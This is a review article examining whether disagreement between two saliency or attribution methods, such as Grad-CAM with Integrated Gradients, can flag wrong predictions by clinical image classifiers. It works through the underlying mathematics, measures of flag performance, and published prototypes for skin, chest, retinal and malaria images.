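# Disagreement Between Two Explanation Methods as a Self-Check in Clinical Deep-Learning Classifiers

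## What the check is and how explanation maps are made

A clinical image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights that people cannot interpret directly. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, the result is usually an explanation map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which the software lays over the original image.

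Two explanation methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Some clinical designs run two explanation methods on every prediction, score how closely the two maps agree, and request human review when the score is low. This check needs neither the correct answer nor a second classifier, so a hospital could run it on each new patient.

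### One radiograph through the check

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network called DenseNet-121 on a large public collection of chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They did not test a conflict check, but their network gives realistic sizes for an example. (They use "flag" for a finding that the model calls positive. Here that is a positive call, and a flag is always a request for review.)

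The software shrinks the radiograph to 320 × 320 pixels, and the network returns scores for 14 findings. Suppose the score for effusion, fluid around the lung, exceeds its threshold, so the classifier reports effusion. Two explanation methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, then each produce a map for that score. The software keeps the most strongly highlighted tenth of each map, which is 10,240 of 102,400 pixels. Suppose the two regions share 2,048 pixels and together cover 18,432. Their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, is then 0.11. If the developers have set the IoU threshold at 0.3, the software flags the case and a radiologist reviews it. An IoU of 0.5 would not have triggered a review. The flag does not change the prediction, and the radiologist cannot tell from it which map to trust, if either.

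### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers leaves a stack of small grids, the feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by its effect on the score of the class they want to explain. Write $A^k$ for grid number $k$ and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before its conversion to a probability. The program computes the gradient of $y^c$, meaning how much the score would change with a small change in each cell of the grid, and averages it over the $Z$ cells:

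$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. The map is coarse, with a grid of 14 × 14 cells for VGG, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 10 × 10 for the DenseNet above. Each cell in the DenseNet grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in a finished map come from stretching the grid to the size of the image.

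DenseNet-121 averages each final grid and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the cells of the Grad-CAM map therefore add up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant, before the program removes negative values. For networks of this kind, Grad-CAM is the class score spread over the image, so it cannot be an independent measurement of the decision.

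### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a defect of plain gradients. Take a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$, for images usually an all-black picture, and to accumulate gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

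$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the attributions of all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

In practice, the program approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the integral, and each step requires one gradient computation. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the expected total and to use more steps if they do not.

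The map has a value for every pixel. On a retinal photograph from a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, the method gave positive values to the edges of lesions and negative values to their interiors. Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid, so its map for such a lesion would be a blob several times as wide as the lesion. The two maps could overlap very little even though both mark the same lesion. A pixel that already has the baseline's value gets zero credit, whatever its role in the picture.

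### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the classifier as a closed box and learn about it only by changing the input. The name LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program divides the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and makes $N$ copies in which it greys out a random selection of them. It runs the classifier $f$ on every copy $z$. Then it fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for the superpixels kept and removed, by minimising

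$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original image, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, so copies that resemble the original count most. The program also limits how many superpixels can have non-zero weights. Each remaining weight becomes the map's value for that superpixel, so the size of the superpixels sets the map's resolution.

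Each explanation requires $N$ runs of the classifier. In 2016 this took about ten minutes per image for Inception, a large image network of the time. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per explanation and, because of the computation required, explained at most 500 radiographs from each hospital site. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) compared four networks for malaria diagnosis. On an ordinary processor, one image took 21 milliseconds with a small network (ResNet-18) and 294 milliseconds with a vision transformer, a much larger design. At those speeds, running 1,000 copies one after another in a clinic without a graphics processor would take about 21 seconds with the small network and nearly five minutes with the transformer. Because the copies are random, LIME explanations also have sampling uncertainty, one of the sources of doubt that *Why Should You Trust My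 Explanation?* (2019) examines.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are now the $M$ features of the input, either pixels or superpixels. The payoff $f_x(S)$ is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. Feature $i$ receives

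$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\big)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. In words, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that feature $i$ makes when its turn comes. The values sum to the difference between the model's output for this image and its average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing the output into a sum of per-feature credits has this property together with two further ones: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger.

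Exact computation is out of reach for images. Fifty superpixels already have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Every SHAP map of an image is therefore an estimate, and the estimators differ a good deal. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to masked copies just as LIME does, with other weights. If $s$ is the number of superpixels kept, the weight of a copy is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

which is large for copies that keep nearly everything and equally large for copies that keep almost nothing. LIME favours only copies close to the original, and its result is in general not the Shapley value. Gradient-based SHAP takes another route. It computes Integrated Gradients from many baselines, drawn from real images, and averages the results, which gives a value for each pixel. Chapagai and colleagues used this version with 50 background radiographs and 100 samples per explanation. A paper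 that reports "SHAP" without naming the estimator may thus have used a close relative of LIME or a close relative of Integrated Gradients, a difference that bears directly on how much the second map in a check can add to the first.

| Method | Work for one map | Grain of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Final feature grid, such as 10 × 10 or 14 × 14, stretched to image size |
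| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Single pixels |
| LIME | One classifier run per masked copy, for example 1,000 | Superpixels |
| Kernel SHAP | One classifier run per masked copy | Superpixels |
| Gradient-based SHAP | One gradient computation per sample, for example 100 | Single pixels |

Concept-based methods explain a classifier's output using concepts a clinician would recognise instead of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presents one such method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A user collects example images of a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky margins, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates them from control images. TCAV then reports the fraction of cases in which a shift in that direction raises the class score. Because the output is a number for each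 concept and class, it can't be overlaid on another method's explanation map.

### Right, faithful, in agreement

A correct prediction, a faithful explanation, and agreement between two explanations can each be missing when the other two are present. Faithfulness means how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used.

Two faithful maps can agree even when the prediction is wrong. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) note that classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, have learned to rely on the chest drain used to treat it. If a patient's lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place, such a classifier could report a pneumothorax. Grad-CAM and LIME would both highlight the drain, so the check would raise no flag. Such errors can also occur without a shortcut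 like the drain. Chapagai and colleagues observe that a confident false positive rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is for a true positive.

Faithfulness can also fail on its own. The same review describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, step by step. Several popular methods still produced similar maps, which followed edges and textures in the picture. If a network correctly identifies an enlarged heart, two such methods might both trace the heart's outline and so agree, even though neither map depends on what the network learned.

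Two explanation methods can disagree even when nothing else is wrong, as a small calculation by Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Let a score equal the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. A classifier would behave this way if it required two signs of a disease and scored the case by the weaker one. On the straight path from the baseline, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole score of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley calculation adds the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Both sets of credits sum to the score and describe the same function exactly, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". The check could therefore flag a correct diagnosis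 from such a classifier only because the two methods divide credit by different rules.

A conflict check measures whether two explanation methods agree, and its designers hope to learn from this whether the prediction is correct. Nothing in the mathematics connects agreement to correctness, so the connection has to be established from data. Durak and colleagues take a large discrepancy between methods as a warning of unstable explanations, dependence on the method, or complex model behaviour. They recommend further evaluation in such cases, but they do not list a wrong prediction as something a discrepancy indicates.

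### Other comparisons that go by the name of disagreement

Disagreement between models is a different signal from disagreement between explanation methods. A deep ensemble runs several independently trained networks on the same image and uses the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. Two networks can return the same label using different parts of the image. Two explanation methods can also conflict over one network's prediction even when every other network would confirm it. Ensembles also require the hospital to train and run more than one classifier.

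Comparing a model with a doctor requires a doctor to read each case, and a flag should help ration that work. Comparing a map with an expert's annotation requires an outline of the lesion, which is available for benchmark images but not for new patients. Chapagai and colleagues made this second comparison for 520 findings on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. The peak of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, while the point that other radiologists marked as most representative fell inside it for 88.8%. This result measures localisation, which is separate from agreement between maps, because two maps can coincide even when both miss the lesion.

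### Measuring how well flags find errors

An evaluator needs images with known answers to test whether a check works. Each prediction then falls into one of four cells. The invented counts below are for a classifier that gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong.

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 135 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 765 | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

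The catch rate is the share of wrong predictions that the check flags, 40 of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags, 135 of 900, or 15%. Flag precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, 40 of 175, or about 23%. The review rate is the share of all predictions that go to a human, 175 of 1,000, or 17.5%. The baseline for comparison is a check that flags 175 cases at random, which would on average have a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 17.5% each and a flag precision of 10%, the classifier's overall error rate.

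Flag precision depends heavily on how common errors are among the predictions being checked. In the half of the NIH test data that Chapagai and colleagues reserved for evaluation, the DenseNet made 9,296 positive predictions, of which 5,908 were wrong, and 120,640 negative predictions, of which 4,092 were wrong. (The NIH labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports, so some of these "errors" are probably errors in the labels.) A check that flags 40% of wrong predictions and 15% of correct ones, as above, would have a flag precision of 82% on the positive predictions and below 9% on the negative ones. Readers therefore need to know which predictions the evaluator counted to interpret a precision figure.

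All four measures also change with the threshold. The failure-detection AUROC avoids this by using the agreement score directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three right predictions have agreement scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and two wrong ones have 0.55 and 0.2. The right prediction has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one below 0.5 means that right predictions tend to have lower agreement scores than wrong ones.

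The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes when a clinic accepts only the predictions with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate within that share. In the same example, as the clinic accepts predictions one at a time from the highest score down, the error rate is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The last value is the classifier's overall error rate. Chapagai and colleagues compute the area under the curve as the average of these values, here about 0.20, and lower is better. On their radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive calls were wrong. Among the half furthest above the decision threshold, 42.1% were wrong, which is one point on such a curve.

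Jaeger and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, want one standard score that applies to every kind of confidence measure and accounts for effects on the classifier. They rank methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which depends on both how well the predictions are ordered and how accurate the classifier is. Even a perfect ordering of the five predictions above would leave an area of 0.13, because two of them are wrong and full coverage must include them. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also reports the excess area, which removes that unavoidable part and is 0.07 here. The unavoidable part is the same for two checks on the same classifier and images, so the plain area is enough to compare them. It is not enough to compare checks on classifiers of different accuracy, because the more accurate classifier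 can have the smaller area even if its check is worse.

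## The clinical reasons for the check and the designs proposed

Measuring a flag's performance requires images for which the correct answer is known, but a clinician reading a new scan doesn't have that answer. A biopsy result may take days, and there may be no biopsy if the software detects nothing suspicious. Any warning during the reading has to come from the image, the classifier and its explanations.

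The classifier's own confidence is the easiest warning to obtain, but a wrong output can look as confident as a right one. Most classifiers use a function called softmax to convert their raw scores into values that sum to one, and the largest value can be mistaken for the probability that the diagnosis is right. Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025) argue in *UbiQVision* that this value is a single estimate with no indication of the network's uncertainty, and that standard networks tend to be overconfident on images unlike those they were trained on. Poor lighting or an artefact in a retinal photograph could therefore lead to a confident false diagnosis.

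An explanation map might help the clinician notice such a case, but it can also give false reassurance. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022), a review of uncertainty methods in medical imaging, warns that explanations may make users wrongly believe they understand the network. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that Saporta and colleagues tested seven kinds of saliency map on chest radiographs and found that all seven did significantly worse than radiologists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial with 35 neurosurgeons in which 31% of the changes of mind prompted by explanations were incorrect.

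Proponents of the check add a second map because a clinician who sees only Grad-CAM cannot tell when Integrated Gradients would have highlighted a different part of the image. The two maps can also be compared without a label. *Position* cites a theoretical result that no single attribution method can faithfully approximate a model's behaviour in all cases, which is a further reason to run more than one.

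### The premise

For the flag to find errors, conflict has to be more common when the prediction is wrong. In the terms used above, the catch rate $c$ has to exceed the false alarm rate $f$. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, then

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{ce}{ce + f(1-e)}$$

and this is greater than $e$ exactly when $c > f$. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, a false alarm rate of 40% instead of 15% would equal the catch rate, and flag precision would fall from 23% to the overall error rate of 10%. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, state the premise as a hypothesis for their prototype and know of no earlier test of it.

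Some proponents make the weaker claim that conflict marks an explanation the clinician should not rely on. This is easier to defend, because if two reasonable methods highlight different regions, what the clinician sees depends on which method the developer installed, and that is worth knowing even if the diagnosis is right. But the weaker claim justifies only a warning about the map, and a request to review the diagnosis still needs the stronger premise. It is also unclear what the clinician should do about the conflict, since the interviews and surveys in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* found no principled method that even specialists use to resolve such conflicts.

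### A hazard analysis of clinician and software

The most fully worked-out design comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) derive the check using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This is a four-step safety engineering method for finding accidents that can arise from the way people and machines direct and inform one another, even when no component breaks.

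The first step is to identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Hagiwara and colleagues list four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, loss of the clinician's trust in the system, and unreliable diagnoses. Their five hazards include automation bias (relying too much on the software), its opposite, algorithm aversion, and inconsistent or unclear explanations.

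The second step draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs and informs whom. Here it consists mainly of the clinician, the diagnostic software and the software's explanation module. Five control actions connect them:

- the software provides a diagnosis;
- the clinician asks for clarification;
- the module explains the diagnosis;
- the clinician verifies it;
- the clinician makes the final decision.

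In the third step, the analysts ask whether each of these actions could become dangerous if it is missing or wrong, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops too soon, or lasts too long. Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs) this way. UCA-2 is an incorrect or misleading diagnosis from the software. UCA-8 is an incomplete or unclear explanation that leads the clinician to misread the software's reasoning. In the last three, the clinician does not review the output adequately (UCA-10), relies on it without checking the reasoning (UCA-11), or disregards it altogether (UCA-12).

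In the last step, the team looked for causes and identified 22 loss scenarios. In one, the explanation is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case, and the clinician draws the wrong conclusion. The scenarios fall into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. The team pursued the last two areas.

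They had also excluded data quality and algorithmic failures from the analysis at the outset. The analysis can therefore support telling a clinician about conflicting explanations, but it gives no reason to think that such conflicts accompany wrong diagnoses, because it leaves out most causes of wrong diagnoses.

### Guideline G5 and the interface

Six guidelines follow from the unsafe control actions: clear explanations (G1), open communication of the system's status and reliability (G2), explanations on demand (G3), calibrated trust (G4), consistency across explanation methods (G5) and a low mental load (G6). Only G5 leads to a conflict check, and Hagiwara and colleagues trace it to UCA-8 alone. Under G5, the outputs of the explanation methods should be aligned, and the interface should clearly indicate any discrepancy. These two requirements are in tension, because a developer could meet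 the first by installing two closely related methods that nearly always agree, which would leave the interface with almost no discrepancies to show.

The team built a working prototype of the interface. It shows an agreement score, which measures how consistent the explanation methods are, beside the classifier's confidence score for the diagnosis. A large language model writes a short summary of the explanations and suggests next steps. The same screen shows patient details and prompts that encourage the clinician to engage with the case. When agreement is low, the design allows for a visual warning, a prompt to reflect, or a generated text that clarifies where the disagreement comes from, though specialists have no established procedure for determining this.

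All of these responses go to the clinician already looking at the case. The prototype does not send the image to a second reader, so a flag takes up some of that clinician's attention.

Hagiwara and colleagues illustrate the intended use with an atypical nevus, a benign mole of irregular appearance, which the software classifies as melanoma with high confidence. The agreement score for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is 0.363, which counts as low. Because confidence is high but agreement is low, the clinician reviews the lesion again before accepting the diagnosis. A conflict score could therefore help when the classifier is confident but wrong, although the scenario is constructed and no clinician took part in it.

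### The test on 40 skin images

The measurements come from 40 test images in PH2, a public collection of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classified the lesions as nevi or melanomas. Hagiwara and colleagues ran two comparisons on each image.

The software compared the Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps spatially. It rescaled both maps to values between 0 and 1, kept the pixels above a fixed threshold, and computed the IoU of the two regions. The mean IoU was 0.13, with a variance of 0.01.

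The other comparison was between concepts. TCAV already scores each concept, so the team projected SHAP's explanations onto the same list of concepts to get comparable scores. The team measured agreement on each image as the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. The mean similarity was 0.70 and the variance was 0.15.

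Both comparisons use the same cut-offs. A score of 0.5 or more counts as high agreement and suggests coherent, potentially more reliable explanations. A score of 0.4 or less counts as low agreement and may indicate a higher risk of misinterpretation or overconfidence. Scores between 0.4 and 0.5 are unclassified. Using the same cut-offs for both scales is also doubtful, since an IoU of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.4 do not describe the same degree of similarity.

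### How many images the rule would flag

Hagiwara and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 images fell at or below 0.4. The mean and the variance are nevertheless enough to set a minimum. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values that can lie far above the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a score $X$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any positive distance $t$,

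$$P(X \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

The cut-off of 0.4 is 0.27 above the mean IoU of 0.13, so the share of images that reach it is at most

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.27^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.0829} \approx 12.1\%$$

At least 87.9% of the images therefore have a lower score. Out of 40, that means at least 36.

The published mean and variance are both rounded, which matters when the variance is as small as 0.01. In the worst case, the true mean is just under 0.135 and the true variance just under 0.015. At most 17.6% of the images could then reach 0.4, so at least 33 of the 40 would still fall below that cut-off. By the same calculation for the upper cut-off, at most four images could have been labelled as high agreement, or at most two if the published figures are exact.

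A rule that flags 36 of 40 images can hardly separate wrong predictions from correct ones. The article gives no error count, but if AlexNet was wrong on 8 of the images and the rule flagged all 8, which is the best case for the rule, the catch rate would be 100%. The rule would also flag 28 of the 32 correct predictions, a false alarm rate of 87.5%. About 22% of flagged predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions, so the clinician would learn almost nothing from the warning.

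A cut-off low enough to avoid flagging most images would also miss the nevus example, if its score of 0.363 is an IoU like the others. It would then lie 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so by the same inequality at least 34 of the 40 images scored lower, or at least 32 allowing for rounding. The example of dangerous conflict would therefore have some of the best agreement in the set. One case cannot show that wrong predictions generally have higher agreement, but this one does not support the premise either.

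The low average IoU of 0.13 may mostly reflect the difference in resolution between Grad-CAM's coarse maps and Integrated Gradients' pixel-level maps, rather than ambiguity in the diagnosis.

The published figures for the concept scores do not narrow the alarm rate much. The mean is 0.70 and the variance is 0.15. By the lower-tail form of Cantelli's inequality, at most 62.5% of images, or 25 of 40, could have scored at or below 0.4. At least one must have scored below 0.4, because scores that all lay between 0.4 and 1 with that mean could have a variance of at most 0.09. A tool that sent one image in 40 for review would be very different from one that sent 25. Hagiwara and colleagues add only that a subset scored below 0.50.

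### Did conflict go with error?

Hagiwara and colleagues did not compare the agreement scores of correct and incorrect predictions, so none of the four measures of a flag can be computed from their results.

Instead, they manually inspected the images with low agreement and often found ambiguous or complex visual patterns. They give no count. They also do not describe a similar inspection of images with high agreement, which would be necessary to tell whether complex patterns are more common when agreement is low. Nearly every image had low agreement on the spatial score, so a description of those images nearly describes the whole test set.

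In places, Hagiwara and colleagues go further than this evidence, saying their analysis demonstrates that disagreement is a "meaningful indicator of potential safety risks". They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they concede the two most important points. Several methods can agree closely while all reflecting the same wrong or biased behaviour of the model. Disagreement also does not necessarily imply a wrong diagnosis, because different methods may capture different aspects of the model's reasoning. They therefore want to use agreement as one signal among several, alongside robustness tests, performance validation and human oversight.

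They also caution that the evaluation used simulated scenarios and retrospective analysis, and that nobody has yet measured how the scores affect clinicians' trust or workload. Clinicians might rely on the generated summary without opening the explanations beneath it, which would be a form of automation bias. Showing two scores side by side could add to their mental load. The results may not apply to fields other than skin imaging, and an STPA depends on detailed knowledge of local workflow, which differs between hospitals.

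### UbiQVision: one method across three networks

Dubey and colleagues also propose sending doubtful images to a human, but they look for conflict between networks instead of between explanation methods. They apply one explanation method, SHAP, to a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and compare the resulting maps.

The procedure turns each SHAP value into a piece of evidence. Let $\phi$ be the value of a pixel for one network and $w$ the weight of that network, which depends on its performance on 100 validation images. A positive $\phi$ gives the diagnosis a belief mass of

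$$m = w\,\tanh(\lambda\phi)$$

and a negative $\phi$ gives a mass of the same form to the opposite conclusion. Whatever remains up to 1 counts as ignorance. The constant $\lambda$, which Dubey and colleagues set at 100, decides how quickly a small SHAP value becomes strong evidence. Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence from several sources, then combines the networks. It multiplies their masses, discards the products that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The result is three maps: belief (evidence for the diagnosis), plausibility (1 minus the evidence against it) and uncertainty (the gap between the two).

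A calculation with one pixel and two networks shows what these maps measure. Each network assigns a mass of 0.3, which is realistic because the weights in the malaria experiment were between 0.31 and 0.37.

| What the two networks find at the pixel | Belief | Plausibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find evidence for the disease | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| One finds evidence for it, the other against it | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
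| Neither finds anything | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Conflict lowers plausibility but hardly changes uncertainty. High uncertainty mainly means that the networks found nothing. The proposal for retinal screening is to flag images with high aggregate uncertainty for an ophthalmologist, but this rule would tend to flag healthy eyes. In the published examples, the maps of a healthy retina and an uninfected blood cell show high uncertainty nearly everywhere, although Dubey and colleagues think the networks probably classify the blood cell correctly. Because most people in a screening programme are healthy, the rule could lead to a great many unnecessary reviews.

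The plausibility map is closer to a conflict check. For a brain scan without dementia, it shows light speckles where one network found evidence of disease and another did not. Dubey and colleagues suggest that these speckles should prompt a more careful review. However, they attribute the speckles to noise in the ResNet, so a flag based on them might reflect that network's noise more often than a difficulty in the patient's scan.

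The experiments covered 27,558 blood cells, 6,400 brain scans and 1,986 retinal photographs. Dubey and colleagues give example maps and distributions of the three quantities, but they do not set a cut-off for a flag or report how many wrong predictions the flag would find.

### Other uses of agreement and conflict

Some systems use agreement between explanation methods to decide what the clinician sees. *ColonScopeX* (2025) describes a system for the early diagnosis of colorectal cancer that runs LIME and SHAP, keeps the features that both rate as important, and gives the clinician a summary. This may remove some artifacts of either method, but it also hides their disagreement. A patient for whom the methods share one feature gets the same kind of summary as a patient for whom they share ten.

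Other software acts on a single map without asking a human. In *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, a study of dental radiographs, a program rejects a Grad-CAM map if it covers less than 1% of the image or activates more than 30% of the outer border. It rejected 647 of 2,285 maps (28%). For those images, the program blanked out the measurements that depend on the highlighted region, but the neural network still processed the image. The developers audited 100 random maps by eye and found a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 87%. The audit assessed the quality of the maps and did not show whether a bad map goes with a bad diagnosis, but neither of the two designs above comes with even this much checking of its trigger.

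A single map may also help identify errors. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that the entropy of the Grad-CAM map, a measure of how widely the highlighting is spread, distinguished correct from incorrect predictions. If this holds elsewhere, a conflict check would have to outperform this simpler measure to justify running a second method.

Work on health records has measured disagreement between explanations but has not used it to check predictions. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues studied two predictions at hospitals in Brisbane: whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, and whether an adult inpatient would deteriorate within eight hours. They compared SHAP values, logistic regression coefficients, and the gradient-based Deep Taylor Decomposition.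 Agreement on the most important features was generally poor to moderate. For deterioration, only blood oxygen saturation ranked in the top five in all three explanations. They warn that misleading explanations could cause wrong decisions, but their comparison could not flag individual patients because they added up the explanations over the whole dataset. The explanations also came from different kinds of model, so differences between the models may account for part of the disagreement.

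For electrocardiograms, *ExECG* (2026) presents a software toolkit that runs several explanation methods on the same recording and displays the results in one interface, where the user compares them by eye. *ConsensusXAI* instead computes a score for how consistent explanations are across images of the same class. A developer could use this score to detect that a classifier handles one disease erratically, but a clinician needs to know about the patient at hand.

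| Work | What it compares | Trigger | Action | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiwara and colleagues, skin | Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients; TCAV with SHAP | Agreement of 0.4 or less | Warning, prompt or generated text | No |
| Dubey and colleagues, blood cells, brain, retina | SHAP maps of three networks | High uncertainty, no cut-off | Proposed manual review | No |
| *ColonScopeX*, colorectal cancer | LIME with SHAP | Feature important to only one method | Feature left out of the summary | No flag to assess |
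| *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, teeth | One Grad-CAM map with fixed limits | Map too small or too much on the border | Region measurements blanked out | Map quality only |
| Brankovic and colleagues, health records | SHAP, regression coefficients, Deep Taylor Decomposition | None | None | No |

Only the first row describes a check in the sense used here, which applies two explanation methods to one prediction and responds when they conflict. The malaria system of Bitew and colleagues is the other example, and unlike the skin-lesion design, it comes with a count of right and wrong predictions. Both are research prototypes. UbiQVision is a research framework with public code, and its developers tested it on public image collections. None of these works reports a conflict flag in routine clinical use.

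## Choosing the two explanation methods

The mean IoU of 0.13 on the skin images came from applying Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to one network. Another pair of methods might have given a much higher mean IoU on the same 40 images, and far fewer flags. The meaning of a low score therefore depends heavily on the choice of methods, and a developer has to make that choice before setting a threshold.

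### Measured agreement by pair

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared six methods in 2022. On photographs of everyday objects, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the same superpixels in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, was 0.001. Both of these methods score individual pixels. A check that flags images with a correlation below 0.5 would flag few of these photographs if it used LIME and Kernel SHAP, and probably nearly all of them if it used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the difference between superpixels and pixels may be responsible. But LIME and Kernel SHAP are also closely related methods, so the comparison cannot separate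 the effect of resolution from the effect of that similarity.

Chapagai and colleagues compared methods on chest radiographs by anatomical enrichment, which is the share of a map's highlighting that falls inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A map with highlighting spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If the chest fills half the image and all the highlighting lies inside it, the enrichment is 2. They computed enrichment for positive calls and correlated the values from different methods at each hospital site.

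Which two methods agreed best depended on the network. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM and gradient-based SHAP correlated well, and LIME correlated weakly with both. On a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), LIME and SHAP correlated with each other, and Grad-CAM correlated with neither. A hospital that replaced its DenseNet with the transformer and kept Grad-CAM and SHAP would probably see agreement fall sharply, whether or not its diagnoses became less accurate. Enrichment is only an indirect measure of agreement, though, because two maps can have the same enrichment even if one highlights the left lung and the other the right.

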